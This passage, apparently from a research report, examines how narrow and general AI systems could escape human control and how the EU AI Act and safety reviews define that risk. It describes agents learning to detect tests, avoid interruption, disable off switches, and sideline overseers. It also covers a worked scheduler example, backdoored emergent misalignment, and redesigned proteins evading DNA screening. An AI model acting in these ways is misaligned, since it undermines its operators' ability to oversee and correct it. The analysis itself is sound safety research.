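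## What generality adds: broader world models, self-knowledge and wider action

Cicero's planner could not represent Meta, the company that ran it. A system with broader training might be able to represent its operators. It might also learn what kind of thing it is, become able to act outside its task, and pursue goals that its operators would obstruct if they intervened. These changes can happen separately. For example, a pricing algorithm can affect thousands of people without having information about any of them, and a system may learn a great deal about people without gaining any means of affecting them.

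### World models in agents with many goals

The Sokoban network learned part of a model of its game although nobody gave it one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

They describe the agent's environment by a finite set of states, at least two actions, and the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. There are no rewards. Instead, the agent receives a goal as an input, as the goal-conditioned robots did.

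A goal may be a single state to reach or a sequence of them, possibly with particular actions along the way. It may also offer alternatives, so that a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine step by step or finds an engineer and raises the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The only assumption about the agent is that, for every goal up to that depth,

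chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

With δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect one would. The theorem is that anyone who can query this agent's policy can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens half the time, the bound works out as follows:

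| Greatest depth, n | Shortfall, δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |

The last row is the most surprising. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still contain a fairly accurate model, provided its goals are long enough.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a warehouse gate opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and we want to learn that figure from the robot's behaviour alone. We tell the robot to push the gate 20 times, returning to it after each attempt, and offer it two targets: the gate opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot must commit to one with its first move. A perfect robot picks the likelier target. The chance of at most 13 openings is 39%, so when r is 13 it picks "more than 13". The chance of at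 most 14 openings is 58%, so when r is 14 it switches to "at most 14". We divide 14 by the 20 pushes to get an estimate of 70%.

A less competent robot may switch at a slightly different point. If δ is 0.3, it can choose either target when r is 14, because the worse target's 42% is still within 30% of the better one's 58%. It must choose the better target when r is 13 or 15, so our estimate will be either 70% or 75%. More attempts would make the estimate more precise, so the depth of the goals matters.

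The robot could not choose well without information about the gate, so its policy must contain that information somewhere. But Richens and colleagues note that this doesn't show how the agent uses it. The agent may plan with the model, or it may have absorbed the same information as a large set of habits, which could also explain why MuZero played well without search.

They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more data could handle deeper goals and yielded more accurate models. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

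By contrast, even a perfect agent that cares only about the next step need not reveal anything about how likely a particular transition is. If one button opens the gate 30% of the time and another 20%, the agent only has to know that the first is better, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 90% and 80%. This partly supports the idea of restricting systems to immediate outcomes, but Krueger and colleagues found that the procedure around a myopic learner can supply the foresight that the learner lacks.

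### A model of the agent's own world

The theorem concerns the environment in which the agent is competent, and "general" means that the agent can pursue many goals there. A robot that could run any sequence of errands in a maze would need to know the maze thoroughly, but nothing else. Its model would include its operators only if they were part of the environment, as the interruption tile was in DeepMind's off-switch grid.

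The theorem does not cover permanent shutdown, even when the operators are in the environment. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but no action leads back from a permanent shutdown. The assumption would hold for a robot that somebody restarts after every stop, but not for one that somebody scraps.

The agent may also be unaware of rare interventions. If an attendant stops one trip in a thousand, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the largest possible error is 0.0047, almost five times the true probability, so the agent may not have learned that the attendant ever steps in. Such ignorance could be quite common, since people seldom have to interrupt a system that works well.

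An agent needs more knowledge to adapt to many environments than to do many tasks in one. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier result, by Richens and Everitt, that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Suppose the lamp on the attendant's desk and the power to the robot's off switch always come on together. A robot that works only in this warehouse just needs to know that they come on together. But to adapt well if an electrician rewires the desk, a robot needs to know whether the lamp's circuit feeds the switch or the other way round.

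*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see the whole state. Randomness weakens the result. For a transition that happens half the time, with goals of depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12. The proof also requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that may fall short by half could choose between the two targets at random, which would reveal nothing.

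This extension covers operators whom the agent can't see, but only in a peculiar sense, because the goals still refer to the true state of the world. If someone covered all the robot's sensors and then offered it the same two targets for the gate, it could do no better than wander at random until it had pushed the gate 20 times, and it wouldn't know whether it had succeeded. But its first move would still have to be the right choice, which requires knowing the odds of the gate opening. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, a good agent would not have to know the hidden world, and that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

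Another theorem in the same paper requires less generality. It applies to agents that don't act at random and are competent at goals with just two alternatives. Some fairly limited agents should therefore also contain models of their environments, which fits what researchers found in the Sokoban network.

### What a system can learn from human text

A language model can learn about its operators without sharing an environment with them, because people have written so much about themselves. Its training starts with predicting the next piece of a text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains how this one task can teach a model what people do in a situation, what an action leads to, and which action could have produced a given change.

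Predicting text about a robot can require a model to reason about actions and their results, even with no robot present. For example, a maintenance log might read, "The robot was blocking the fire door, so the supervisor pulled the plug, and it stopped." To predict that the supervisor pulled the plug, the model has to predict how a person would act. To predict that the robot stopped, it has to predict the result of that action. If another log begins with a stopped robot and then explains why it stopped, the model has to reason backwards from the outcome.

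The warehouse robot could learn about interruptions only by being interrupted. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of shutdowns, audits and software testing, along with many arguments about whether machines would resist them. Zhu says only that predicting text may produce implicit representations of the world, which training through interaction can strengthen.

The definition of a world model also matters. Zhu notes that researchers use the term for learned simulators, video generators and much else, and proposes defining it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. For Richens and colleagues, a world model must predict what each action leads to. A language model might have an excellent model of off switches in the broad sense and still be bad at predicting what will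 happen if it runs a particular command on a particular server.

Language models learn behaviour from text as well as facts. People who write about somebody trying to stop them usually also describe how they responded, so a model that learns to predict such passages learns the response as well as the situation. Cicero's excuse about its girlfriend did not affect the moves its planner chose, but a system that used the same language model to write messages and choose actions would have nothing separating what it writes from what it does.

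### Knowing that it is a test

Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is, who oversees it and whether people are training, testing or using it. The agents in DeepMind's supervisor grid had none, although they behaved worse when the supervisor was absent.

A system trained on text can know general facts, such as that companies train language models and test them before release. It then has to work out which of these facts apply to it now. Zhu describes a generalist agent as being in an environment that stays the same for the length of a task. The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to infer what it can from its history of observations and actions. Testing and real use can be two such environments.

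Suppose half of an agent's tasks are tests, and one kind of clue, such as an obviously invented customer name, appears in 80% of tests and 20% of real tasks. After one clue, the agent should put the chance of a test at 80%. After two independent clues it should be 94% sure, and after three, 98%. An agent that forgets each clue before it meets the next can't combine them. Memory and long tasks therefore make tests easier to recognise, even if the agent gets no better at noticing any single clue.

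Narrow systems can also detect tests. The self-copying programs that played dead, for example, had evolved a response to one particular test. A general-purpose system could use its knowledge of what tests are for and how people tend to build them to recognise a test unlike any in its training.

Researchers can measure a system's ability to tell tests from real use by showing it records of both and asking which are which. A high score would show that the system can tell the difference when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or that it would act differently as a result. To find that out, researchers would have to give it the same task with and without clues that it is being tested, and compare what it does.

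### Wider action and longer tasks

Knowing about its operators makes little difference to a system that can't affect them. A system that plays Sokoban, for example, can only move in four directions. A language-model agent typically acts by writing text, which other software turns into commands, web requests or messages. Designers can't list everything such an agent might do, so they can only try to limit which programs and networks its commands reach.

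Long tasks change the incentives too. By the earlier rule, avoiding a stop pays when pV, the chance of a stop times the value of the goal, exceeds the cost c. Suppose operators interrupt an agent in 1% of the hours it works, and that an interrupted task earns nothing. With V = 10 and c = 2, the comparison looks like this:

| Length of task | Chance of an interruption | Expected loss, pV | Does avoidance pay? |
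|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 0.1 | No |
| 10 hours | 10% | 1.0 | No |
| 100 hours | 63% | 6.3 | Yes |

The rows differ only in the length of the task. The operators' behavior and the value the agent places on success are the same in each. The table assumes that training or planning takes the loss into account, which the off-policy learners discussed earlier would not do.

None of the narrow systems described so far could have hacked Hugging Face, as OpenAI's agents reportedly did. A chess program can't break into a company's computers, even if that would help it win. But a break-in alone doesn't show why the agent did it. An agent might attack another company's computers because it misjudged the limits of its task, because something stored there would improve its score, or because the attack would put it beyond its operators' control. Any of these could be dangerous, but they need different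 fixes.

Ward and colleagues' test for intent would help to distinguish between these motives. If agents stop attacking when they already have the information that the attack would yield, they were probably after the information. If they stop only when the operators can no longer interrupt them, they were more likely trying to avoid control. Researchers would need to run such tests in a sealed copy of the original environment, since a changed prompt could reveal to the agents that they were being tested.

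### How goal-directed is a language-model agent?

A broad system may contain more knowledge than a narrow one and still be less focused on a single goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model small enough for the researchers to examine its internals. They gave the model a text description of a grid, including the model's position, the walls and a goal square, and had it choose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

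In 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% in 15-by-15 grids. When the researchers rotated a grid, reflected it or swapped the start with the goal, the agent's performance didn't change significantly. This is some evidence of goal-directedness, because an agent that relied on a habit such as going to the top right would have done worse in some versions.

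They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key.

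Langosco and colleagues' agent also hoarded useless keys, but anyone who looked at its training levels could have guessed that it might. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the language model had learned to associate keys with progress from what people write about games. If so, the model's distraction came from text unrelated to the task, and a tester would have found it much harder to predict.

The researchers also looked for a map of the grid inside the model. They trained probes to identify what was in each square from the model's internal activity just before it started to reason in words. A small neural network probe was right about 70% of the time or slightly more. Where it did best, it reached 75.7%, compared with only 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The maps were blurred, usually placing the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but showing walls poorly.

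These maps might explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate, as one would expect of an agent that pursues its goal with a faulty picture of where things are. This figure needs some caution, because two of the four directions are often equally good in open grids, so a wrong move has a fair chance of matching a wrong map. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded maps, about 87% against 82.5%, so the probes evidently missed some of the information in the model.

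The evidence for plans is weaker. Another decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves from its internal activity. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned in words, compared with 41.5% before. But it was better at longer sequences before the reasoning, when it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would get all five right only 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because a route through a grid often continues in the same direction.

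Changing the language model's internal activity had little effect on its moves unless the researchers changed every layer at once, and even then only at certain points in the text. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the representations they found cause the behaviour. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, changing the plan in a single layer usually redirected the player. These two studies therefore give stronger evidence of a working internal plan in the small narrow network than in the general-purpose model. The language model's plans may be harder to find, or it may do much of its planning in the text it writes while reasoning.

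### Whether general ability has to bring agency

Some AI safety researchers think a system could have general ability without having goals, just as a person's visual system does very sophisticated work without having any. They regard agency as a set of abilities, such as making long plans and choosing among them by their outcomes, that appear only if training selects for them. A model trained only to answer questions might learn to answer ones that no human can, without acquiring any of those abilities. These researchers also appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hardest is often easy for machines, and the reverse. On this view, scientific research might be easier for machines than wanting things, a capacity that evolution built into animals over a very long time.

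The same researchers see several pressures in the other direction. An agent that considers the later effects of its actions will usually do better at long, open-ended tasks, especially if it has competitors. Buyers will often prefer a system that can work out for itself how to do a broad job. Goals learned on a small scale may also grow, as they have in people who devote their lives to events centuries away, even though evolution did not select for caring about such distant events.

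These positions are compatible. If agency arises only when training selects for it, how agentic future systems are depends on what developers choose to train, and the disagreement is about whether they will have good reasons to train something other than agents.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes that general capability could come from a large and growing collection of AI services, including the service of developing new ones. He argues that people want AI systems for particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single task requires every ability. A company that needed a new ability would have it built and tested as a product, without needing an agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

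Drexler's services can have very broad knowledge of the world. Translation, his example, benefits from such knowledge but remains a bounded task. So he would reject the assumption that a system becomes dangerous simply by knowing more than its job requires, as a specialised version of a general model may. In his picture, the translator is safe because its training and outputs concern only translation.

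He also expects practical advantages from keeping the parts separate. Engineers can test a component before they use it, limit the information it receives, restart it from a saved state so that it doesn't accumulate memories, and have independently developed systems check each other's work. Self-driving car companies already do something similar when they gather experience from the whole fleet, train the software centrally, and test an update before any car uses it.

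*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, is the best-known reply to proposals of this kind. It takes its definition of a tool from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool calculates which action would score best on some measure and displays the result for a person to consider. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it suggests a route but does not drive the car.

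By this definition, the two differ by a single step, and that step costs money. If a human reviewer takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, making the software ten times faster makes the whole process only 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times faster, and no improvement in the software can more than double the speed. The owner therefore gains more by removing the reviewer as the software gets faster.

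People may also come to add little to the quality of the decisions. In advanced chess, where human players team up with programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to the essay, by about 2007 the humans' mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Chess is about as narrow a domain as one could find, so the pressure to let a system act for itself doesn't depend on the system being general. The essay's other example is YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video to using reinforcement learning. The same step from prediction to reward gave Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender its incentive to shift people's tastes.

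The essay's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A system that can choose its own data, calculations and experiments should learn more than one that takes whatever it is given. The essay offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it could refrain from acting whenever action doesn't help. But the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain. It also leaves out the harm an agent might do while learning, which is the main reason people prefer tools.

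A different objection is that most of a modern system's ability comes from predicting fixed data, which involves no action. This seems right about how language models acquire their knowledge, and the essay itself says that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to learn complicated things from scratch. But if prediction supplies most of a model's ability, developers can turn the model into an agent with comparatively little further training and some connections to other software. Zhu describes the usual recipe for language models in this order, with text prediction first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

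*Tools want to become agents*, a short post, gives a purely theoretical argument for how a tool could come to act as an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and it may be more capable than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may be to let it act. The argument requires a tool that can represent itself as a resource. It doesn't apply to a narrow tool such as a route planner, which chooses among roads and has no representation of itself, but it could apply to a general-purpose adviser that has one.

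Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people will probably build general agents unless somebody actively prevents it, because so many want to. He also worries that closely interacting services could behave like an agent without anyone having planned it, and that people might build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

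So general ability probably doesn't have to bring agency, and Drexler describes a plausible way to keep them apart, which he argues would serve people's purposes well. But Branwen argues that individual users and companies gain by giving their own systems more freedom, and the spread of language-model agents suggests that this argument has so far been the better guide to what people build.

### Signs that a system has changed

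Operators can look for these changes directly. Each one has a convincing sign and a weaker one that people could easily mistake for it.

| Change | A good sign of it | A misleading sign |
|---|---|---|
| The operators are in its world model | It predicts correctly when people will intervene, in situations new to it | It can explain what an off switch is |
| It knows its own situation | It acts differently when only the clues to a test change | It calls itself an AI system, which its instructions may have told it |
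| It can affect oversight | In a sealed copy of its workplace, testers find permitted actions that delay a stop or alter a log | Its output is text, which looks harmless |
| Intervention threatens its goal | It gives up reward to avoid being stopped, but not when a stop would cost it nothing | It reaches its goal less often after interruptions |

The proof by Richens and colleagues suggests a way to check the first row. Testers could ask an agent to choose between two targets, one it reaches only if the attendant stops at most r trips in 20 and one it reaches only if she stops more. If the testers vary r and the agent's choice switches near the rate at which she actually stops trips, the agent has information about her. The test works only for agents that accept such goals. For other agents, researchers would have to look for the information with probes, as Arghal and colleagues did for walls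 and goal squares.

The changes in the first two rows usually come from training, so a developer knows when to test for them. A system's access to oversight can change at any time, without retraining. For example, if an administrator lets a warehouse scheduling program edit the staff rota, the program can now affect when the attendant is at her desk, even though it still does only one job.

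## Narrow systems in risk evaluation and regulation

No regulator can test every AI system for signs that it might resist its operators, so regulators need an easy way to decide which developers must test for them. The European Union decides by how general and capable a model is. A scheduling program that can change when an attendant is at her desk falls outside such a rule, regardless of what it could do with that control.

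### Who has to look for loss of control in the EU

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A narrow system therefore can't pose a systemic risk in the legal sense, whatever it does. This exclusion follows from the Act's wording rather than from evidence about narrow systems such as chess programs or driving policies.

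The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way for companies to meet the duties that come with systemic risk from general-purpose AI (GPAI). Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

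The code also lists possible sources of these risks. The capabilities include long-horizon planning and detecting whether one is being evaluated, and the propensities include harmful resistance to goal modification and colluding with other AI systems. The code separately lists affordances and circumstances, such as access to tools and the level of human oversight. Researchers have found small-scale versions of a few of these in narrow networks, such as in an A2C agent that learned to disable its off switch, but the code has no provision for looking for them there.

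The European Commission starts with the computation used in training when it decides which models count as general-purpose. It measures this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset takes roughly 10²³ FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model also poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

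Neither threshold is conclusive. A model may lack generality even if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, or be general with less. A company whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as examples of specialised models that don't count as general-purpose. A successor to MuZero could presumably be exempt however much computation it used.

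Other parts of the Act can also apply to narrow systems, because they prohibit some uses of AI and regulate those classed as high-risk. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. But a system with a working stop button could still have learned to avoid the situations in which people press it.

### What the reviews of evidence looked for

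The scientific reviews that regulators read have a similar scope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers general-purpose AI, although it includes systems that people can adapt to a range of tasks, such as AlphaFold 3. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, took the same scope from the report's previous edition.

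*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use.

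The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the direction and quality of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence on situational awareness leaned slightly against it, the two studies of replication pointed in opposite directions, and no study scored highly for how well its results apply to real use. The models studied dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the evidence did not include the agents that attacked real computer systems during tests in 2026.

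Uuk and colleagues say that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The CoinRun agent would meet that definition in a small way, since its developers expected it to fetch the coin. But the review covers only general-purpose agents that seek power, leaving out systems that are merely unpredictable and cases where people gradually hand over decisions. Uuk and colleagues chose the power-seeking case because a system that resists correction is the hardest to recover from. This is a sensible use of limited effort, but it means the review provides no evidence about narrow systems in either direction.

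### Weapons and specialised tools

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explicitly state the assumption behind this scope in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a survey of AI law. They write that general-purpose models have arrived with "risks that narrow and task-specific systems do not carry", and give three: meaningful help towards weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capability, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. The statement is in their introduction, and their research, which is about legal provisions, doesn't test it.

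Judging a system's risk by its agency seems to be wrong for weapons. A biological design tool takes a description of what someone wants, such as a protein with a certain shape, and proposes sequences that might produce it. The tool has no goal outside that task and doesn't need one, because the user supplies the purpose. It could almost entirely lack all three properties that Bengio and colleagues regard as necessary for dangerous agency and still help someone make a weapon.

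Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether this software could detect proteins redesigned with AI. They used openly available design tools to rewrite 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 variants, with different sequences but, in many cases, probably similar structures. The software missed many of them, and after its developers updated it, it still missed about 3% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so the study shows a gap in screening but not that any particular variant would be harmful.

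One could defend Schwab and colleagues by reading "uplift" as help for beginners. A language model can explain a procedure to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, whereas a design tool mostly helps people who already know what to ask for and how to use the answer. This difference is real, but it concerns who gets help, and a skilled person with a better design may be more dangerous than a beginner with good instructions.

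In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes preventing the development of highly autonomous general systems. He would tie regulation mainly to general capability, but he thinks an expert virology system should probably face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. The EU code covers tools that greatly increase the harm a weapon could do, but only if they meet its definition of a general-purpose model. A protein model that generates no language, images or video probably doesn't meet it, though it might well fall within the scope of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

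In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, prohibitions address the uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Prohibitions on use can cover a specialised tool as easily as a language model, but they can't be enforced until somebody misuses the system.

### Whether narrow agents can escape control

The survey's claim about resisting correction is more plausible. Bengio and colleagues think that narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control, even when they far surpass people at their own task. They suggest using a general system that pursues no goals to generate data for training an agent in a single domain, one that excludes persuasion and hacking. Developers could then restrict the agent's actions to its job and have a separate system check each proposed action for possible harm.

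They see two ways this could fail. A narrow agent might find a way to create more capable versions of itself, which seems most likely for a system whose task is designing neural networks. Several narrow agents with complementary skills might also collude, even if nobody programmed them to, because cooperating at people's expense could be the best way for each to reach its goal.

The pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high together are a mild example, though they harmed customers rather than their operators. A similar system could easily work against an operator. Suppose warehouse robots make 80 trips in the day shift and 20 at night, and an attendant, who works one shift, stops half the trips she sees. The scheduling program can edit the rota and gets a point for every completed delivery, so it scores higher if it assigns her to the night shift, where she stops fewer trips.

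| Attendant's shift | Trips stopped | Deliveries completed |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 40 | 60 |
| Night | 10 | 90 |

The scheduler will learn to put the attendant on the night shift. The robots don't change their behaviour, and they would pass any test of whether they avoid her. The scheduler would pass too, if its testers used simulated robots that nobody ever stops. It is doubtful that this counts as collusion, because neither program responds to the other's goals. But people would lose most of their oversight of the robots, and testers would discover this only by running the two programs together.

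Aguirre proposes grading systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in one of these is in tier 1 and, depending on its use, may need a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low) before release. A system strong in two is in tier 2, which requires registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits. A system strong in all three is in tier 3 and needs approval before training starts. Tier 4 covers any model above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or above a certain speed in operation, and such models would be forbidden until governments agreed otherwise.

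He gives examples for each property but doesn't rate every system on all three. The ratings marked with an asterisk are inferences from his definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak* | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Depends on how well it drives* | 1 or 2 |
| MuZero | Weak* | Strong | Strong | 2 |

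The scale places MuZero, which plays board games and Atari, a tier above GPT-4, which can't be right as a ranking of danger. MuZero presumably counts as general because the same design can learn many games, but engineers train a separate network for each game, and each network contains no information about anything else. The scale measures how much a system can do, not what its knowledge and actions are about, so it would work better as a first filter than as a final judgment of danger.

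The proposal's legal provisions deal better with narrowness. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would be liable for harm even without fault, unless they showed that the system was weak, narrow or passive. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one specifically designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. A passive system must have very limited ability to act "even under modest modification", which would exclude a model that a customer could quickly turn into an agent. When counting the computation behind a distilled model, he includes that of the larger model it was distilled from, so developers couldn't make a system look small by leaving it out.

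### Losing control without a takeover

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most discussions of loss of control never explain what control is. They define it as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". Control in this sense is over one's own affairs, so people can lose it without any machine gaining it. They offer the analogy of a farmer who stays hungry, however good his harvest, because he can't cook.

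On their account, control requires four things:

- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls requisite variety.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

A narrow system can damage any of these. Suppose a supermarket lets a forecasting network order its stock, and after a few years nobody counts the shelves. If the forecasts go wrong, the staff can't detect the problem at first, and by the time they notice it, they may no longer know the suppliers well enough to order by hand. The network doesn't represent the staff or resist anything, and an engineer could switch it off at any time, but the shop would then have empty shelves.

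Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can already reduce people's control, and that such losses have been possible for a long time. This is surely true by their definition, and they note that control comes in degrees and at different levels. But a flood or a bankrupt supplier would also reduce a shop's control in this sense. The definition helps find places where people depend on a system they could no longer replace, but it can't settle a dispute about rogue AI because it doesn't pick out systems that act against their operators.

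| Source | What it means to lose control | Could it happen with a narrow system? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Perhaps, but the code covers only the most advanced general-purpose models |
| Song and colleagues | Advanced AI operates outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it | Perhaps, if people hand over too much, but the agenda focuses on general-purpose AI |
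| Uuk and colleagues | Developers can't reliably predict or steer a system | Yes, in a mild form that the review leaves out |
| Chin and colleagues | People can't set goals and reliably achieve them | Yes, and it has probably happened often |

The A2C agent that disabled its off switch fits the first definition best. People could no longer interrupt it during an episode, which meets the definition if we take its words literally, but they could still stop the simulation at any time.

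### One task, general model

Many single-purpose products run on general models. A shop's support assistant may discuss only parcels and refunds, but it runs on a language model trained on text about nearly every other subject. Schwab and colleagues point out that every product built on a model inherits the capabilities the model acquired in training, and that no single application reveals them all.

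Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a narrow task does not necessarily make a general model narrow. They further trained GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, people or AI.

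The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave a bored user dangerous suggestions. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

Two control experiments help explain the result. A model trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so further training on code was not enough by itself. Neither did a model trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. The misalignment apparently came from the kind of assistant the original examples implied, one that quietly harms the person it is helping. The researchers also trained a model to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase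 was present and almost none when it wasn't, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models from more than one company. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even a model with half a billion weights showed the effect. Researchers at OpenAI also reproduced it, and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

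These results are easy to exaggerate. The training data were deliberately bad, the 20% figure comes from questions chosen because they brought out the effect, and saying that AI should enslave humans is different from trying to make it happen. Training on ordinary support transcripts might do no harm. But the experiments are strong evidence against judging a model by the task it was last trained on. A network trained from scratch on flawed code would have had no opinions about humans to change. GPT-4o's earlier training included text about many kinds of malicious characters, and the narrow training seems to have made it more like them.

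The EU rules handle this awkwardly. A company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, and 6,000 training examples average 500 tokens (fragments of words) each. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per weight per token, one pass through the data takes

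6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

If the original training took 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would apply only if the company used nearly two million times as much computation as it did. The European Commission intends the threshold to exempt most companies that adapt models, and there is a good case for that, since few of them could evaluate a frontier model. But the amount of computation used in a modification is a poor guide to how much it changes the model's behaviour.

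The original developer keeps its duties. Under the code, a model can have many versions, including some fine-tuned for different purposes. The developer's risk assessment is supposed to include the most advanced versions, those with few safeguards and those in wide use. One shop's support assistant may be none of these, so it could easily go untested for anything except politeness.

### Evaluating three systems

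An evaluator who ignores the labels "narrow" and "general" can start by asking what a system learned from, what it can affect, and whether its operators are part of its environment. Below are the answers for three imaginary but fairly typical systems.

| | Protein-structure predictor | Driving policy | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learned from | Amino-acid sequences and measured structures | Recordings of human drivers, then rewards in a simulator, with a penalty whenever the safety driver takes over | Text about nearly everything, then a company's support chats |
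| What it can affect | What researchers believe about a protein | The car and everyone near it | Refunds, customer records, and what customers believe and do |
| Whether operators figure in its environment | No | Yes, through takeovers | Yes, through staff who take over chats, and it has also read about people who oversee AI |

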